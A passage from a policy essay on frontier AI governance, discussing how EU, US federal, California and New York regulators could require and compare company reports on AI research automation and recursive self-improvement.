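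Officials also need time to think about what they read. The chairs in Europe praised the AI Office's staff but said constant urgent deadlines meant it was nobody's job to follow the frontier of AI development. They wanted a foresight unit and about 100 people working on AI safety.

OpenAI has suggested that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, should measure recursive self-improvement. That would at least give the information to people who understand it. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the obligations listed in OpenAI's blueprint must be met in order and have prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state. Officials cannot usefully compare companies' reports until someone decides what the companies should measure.

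This is a good reason to send the reports to more than one place, but not to leave them optional. A regulator that has received three routine reports can compare an alarming fourth with them, which a president who first hears from a company during an intelligence explosion cannot do.

### What a fixed list would miss

Any list of reportable events will reflect the worries of the people who wrote it. California's legislators wrote in the act that they wanted timely reports in case dangerous capabilities emerged, but they defined incidents mostly by deaths, injuries and damage. Chan and colleagues' requests for data on computing power, staff and oversight are better suited to an intelligence explosion, but they could also become outdated.

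The European code partly solves this problem. A company must state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for a model's safety would no longer hold, and update its report if one of them occurs. For example, it might write that the argument assumes people review every major research decision. If AI later took over those decisions, the company would have to tell the AI Office, even though no legislator had thought to list that change. A company can still choose vague conditions, and the AI Office would then have to object.

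Another solution is for New York to use its power to add requirements, which its office could start doing in January. It could require every large company to report how much of its research AI does, how fast the research is progressing and who supervises it. New York wouldn't need approval from Congress or the president, but companies might challenge the rule in court, and Trump signed an order in late 2025 meant to curtail state AI laws.
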